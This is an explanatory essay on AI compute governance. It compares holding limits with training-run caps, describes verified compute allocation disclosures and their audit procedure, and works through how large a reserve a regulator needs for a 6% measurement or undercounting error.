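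A holding limit has to cover everything one owner controls, including subsidiaries and rented compute. Even then, it restricts A's harmless work as much as its risky work. If the danger comes from large training runs, the regulator could instead cap each run at, say, 300 units and let A use another 150 to serve customers. This would leave no units unused, provided A has enough other work for them.

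A cap on training runs can create what Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls a "software overhang". If the cap delays runs while developers keep improving their algorithms, the unused improvements accumulate. Developers could make sudden progress when the regulator allows a larger run, and in the meantime China or others could steal the improvements. A cap on runs might therefore need a limit on research compute as well. To enforce either limit, the regulator must know what each operator's chips are being used for, whereas a holding limit requires only a reliable total.

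### Verified compute allocation disclosures

Lifland proposes the verified compute allocation disclosure, or VCAD, to check what companies do with their compute. A company regularly reports how it uses its compute, and an outside auditor checks the report. The auditor has to establish that the compute it can see matches the report, and that the company has no other compute.

Larsen and Dean set out the procedure behind their 15% cap in four steps:

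1. The company logs every workload and the GPU-hours it used (one GPU running for one hour). The log also records who ran the job, when, and on what type of chip. For research, it includes the code and data and shows which other jobs the work started. For inference, it shows which model ran and, for customers' requests, whether the output later fed into training.
2. The company converts the GPU-hours of different chips into a common unit. A mixture of AI systems and people then classifies each workload as capabilities research or something else. The company also estimates its idle compute.
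3. The company publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its chip-conversion ratios, any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimated error rate. It also describes perhaps 30 projects from outside capabilities research, which it picks at random in proportion to their compute.
4. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

The random sample is a useful check. If 6% of the compute in the supposedly harmless projects really went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project about 84% of the time. If only 1% did, the chance would fall to 26%. Someone would still have to recognise such a project from its description.

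Larsen and Dean want companies to publish their figures through a channel that carries penalties for false reports. They would begin with the safety frameworks that large developers publish under California's SB 53, and later move to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. They think this would also make chief executives and boards check the figures more carefully.

#### What a 6% error would mean

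Larsen and Dean argue that their basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that stronger auditing could limit error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to evade it. The 6% is an estimate for a system nobody has built. In their one-line summary of the claim, they also don't specify what it is a percentage of, and the size of the error depends heavily on that.

If true use can exceed reported use by 6%, operators under a limit of 900 units have to keep reported use below 849 (900 ÷ 1.06). If 6% of true use can go unreported, that ceiling is 846 (900 × 0.94). Either way, the regulator needs a reserve of a little over 50 units.

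The 6% could also mean six percentage points of a company's total compute. In that case, a company that reports 15% for capabilities research might be using 21%, which is 40% more than it reported. A company with 2 million H100-equivalents could report using 300,000 of them for this research when it was using 420,000. To be sure the true share stayed within 15%, the regulator would have to cap the reported share at 9%.

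A regulator could verify a limit on all AI compute more easily than a cap on one kind of work. A company can evade a cap on research by labelling research as customer service, but this doesn't change its total compute. The total is wrong only if the company omits compute from the log or measures it badly. The regulator would still have to find undeclared data centres.

### A reserve for measurement error

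In the example, pooling with no reserve leads to 870 units of reported use. If true use is 6% higher, it is 922 units, which exceeds the limit. With fixed quotas, reported use is 720 units and true use could be 763, so the stranded quota keeps true use under the limit that quarter. But if all three operators used their whole quotas, reported use would be 900 units and true use could be 954, so a regulator with fixed quotas also needs a reserve.

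An explicit reserve denies operators much less of what they want than relying on stranded quota does. Capping reported use at 849 leaves them 21 units short of the 870 they want, compared with 150 under fixed quotas. The cap also maintains a safety margin when every operator is busy.

The size of the reserve depends on whether errors cancel. Suppose nine operators each use 100 units, and their measurements have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 6 units. The standard deviation of the total is 18 units, only 2% of 900. Deliberate undercounting doesn't cancel, because every operator that does it errs in the same direction. If each of the nine hid 6 units, the reported total would be 54 units too low. Unless the regulator trusts the operators, it should therefore base the reserve on the largest undercount its auditors could miss.

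A company can undercount its use without committing fraud, for example by interpreting an unclear rule in its own favour, using an outdated conversion ratio, or disagreeing with a contractor about which of them should count a job. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier find that such ambiguities create loopholes in existing laws. They propose accounting standards that would leave less room for gaming without discouraging companies from using compute to reduce risk.

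It is uncertain how soon auditors could reach 6%. According to Ansari, compute rules in the EU, the United States and Britain have relied on figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical check. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate evasion. Even with 95% accuracy, the error in total compute could exceed 5%, because one missed training run could be larger than hundreds of correctly identified jobs. Meters built into chips could help, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

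The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* is more optimistic about the basic measurements. It says outsiders can verify the amount of compute and its division between training and inference today or in the near future, though rivals who don't trust each other would need more secure hardware. In the forum post *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, says the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. He expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably require shutting data centres down until the tools were ready.

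CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor the safety of their models, but the reported commitment doesn't mention compute.

A regulator could encourage better audits by setting each operator's reserve according to how well auditors can check its use. An operator with a quota of 300 units could report up to 283 if its true use could exceed its reported use by 6%, and up to 294 if it could exceed it by 2%. Until audits are good, the reserve has to be large. If the possible excess were 25%, operators sharing the 900 units would have to stop at a reported 720, which is no more than they used with fixed quotas.
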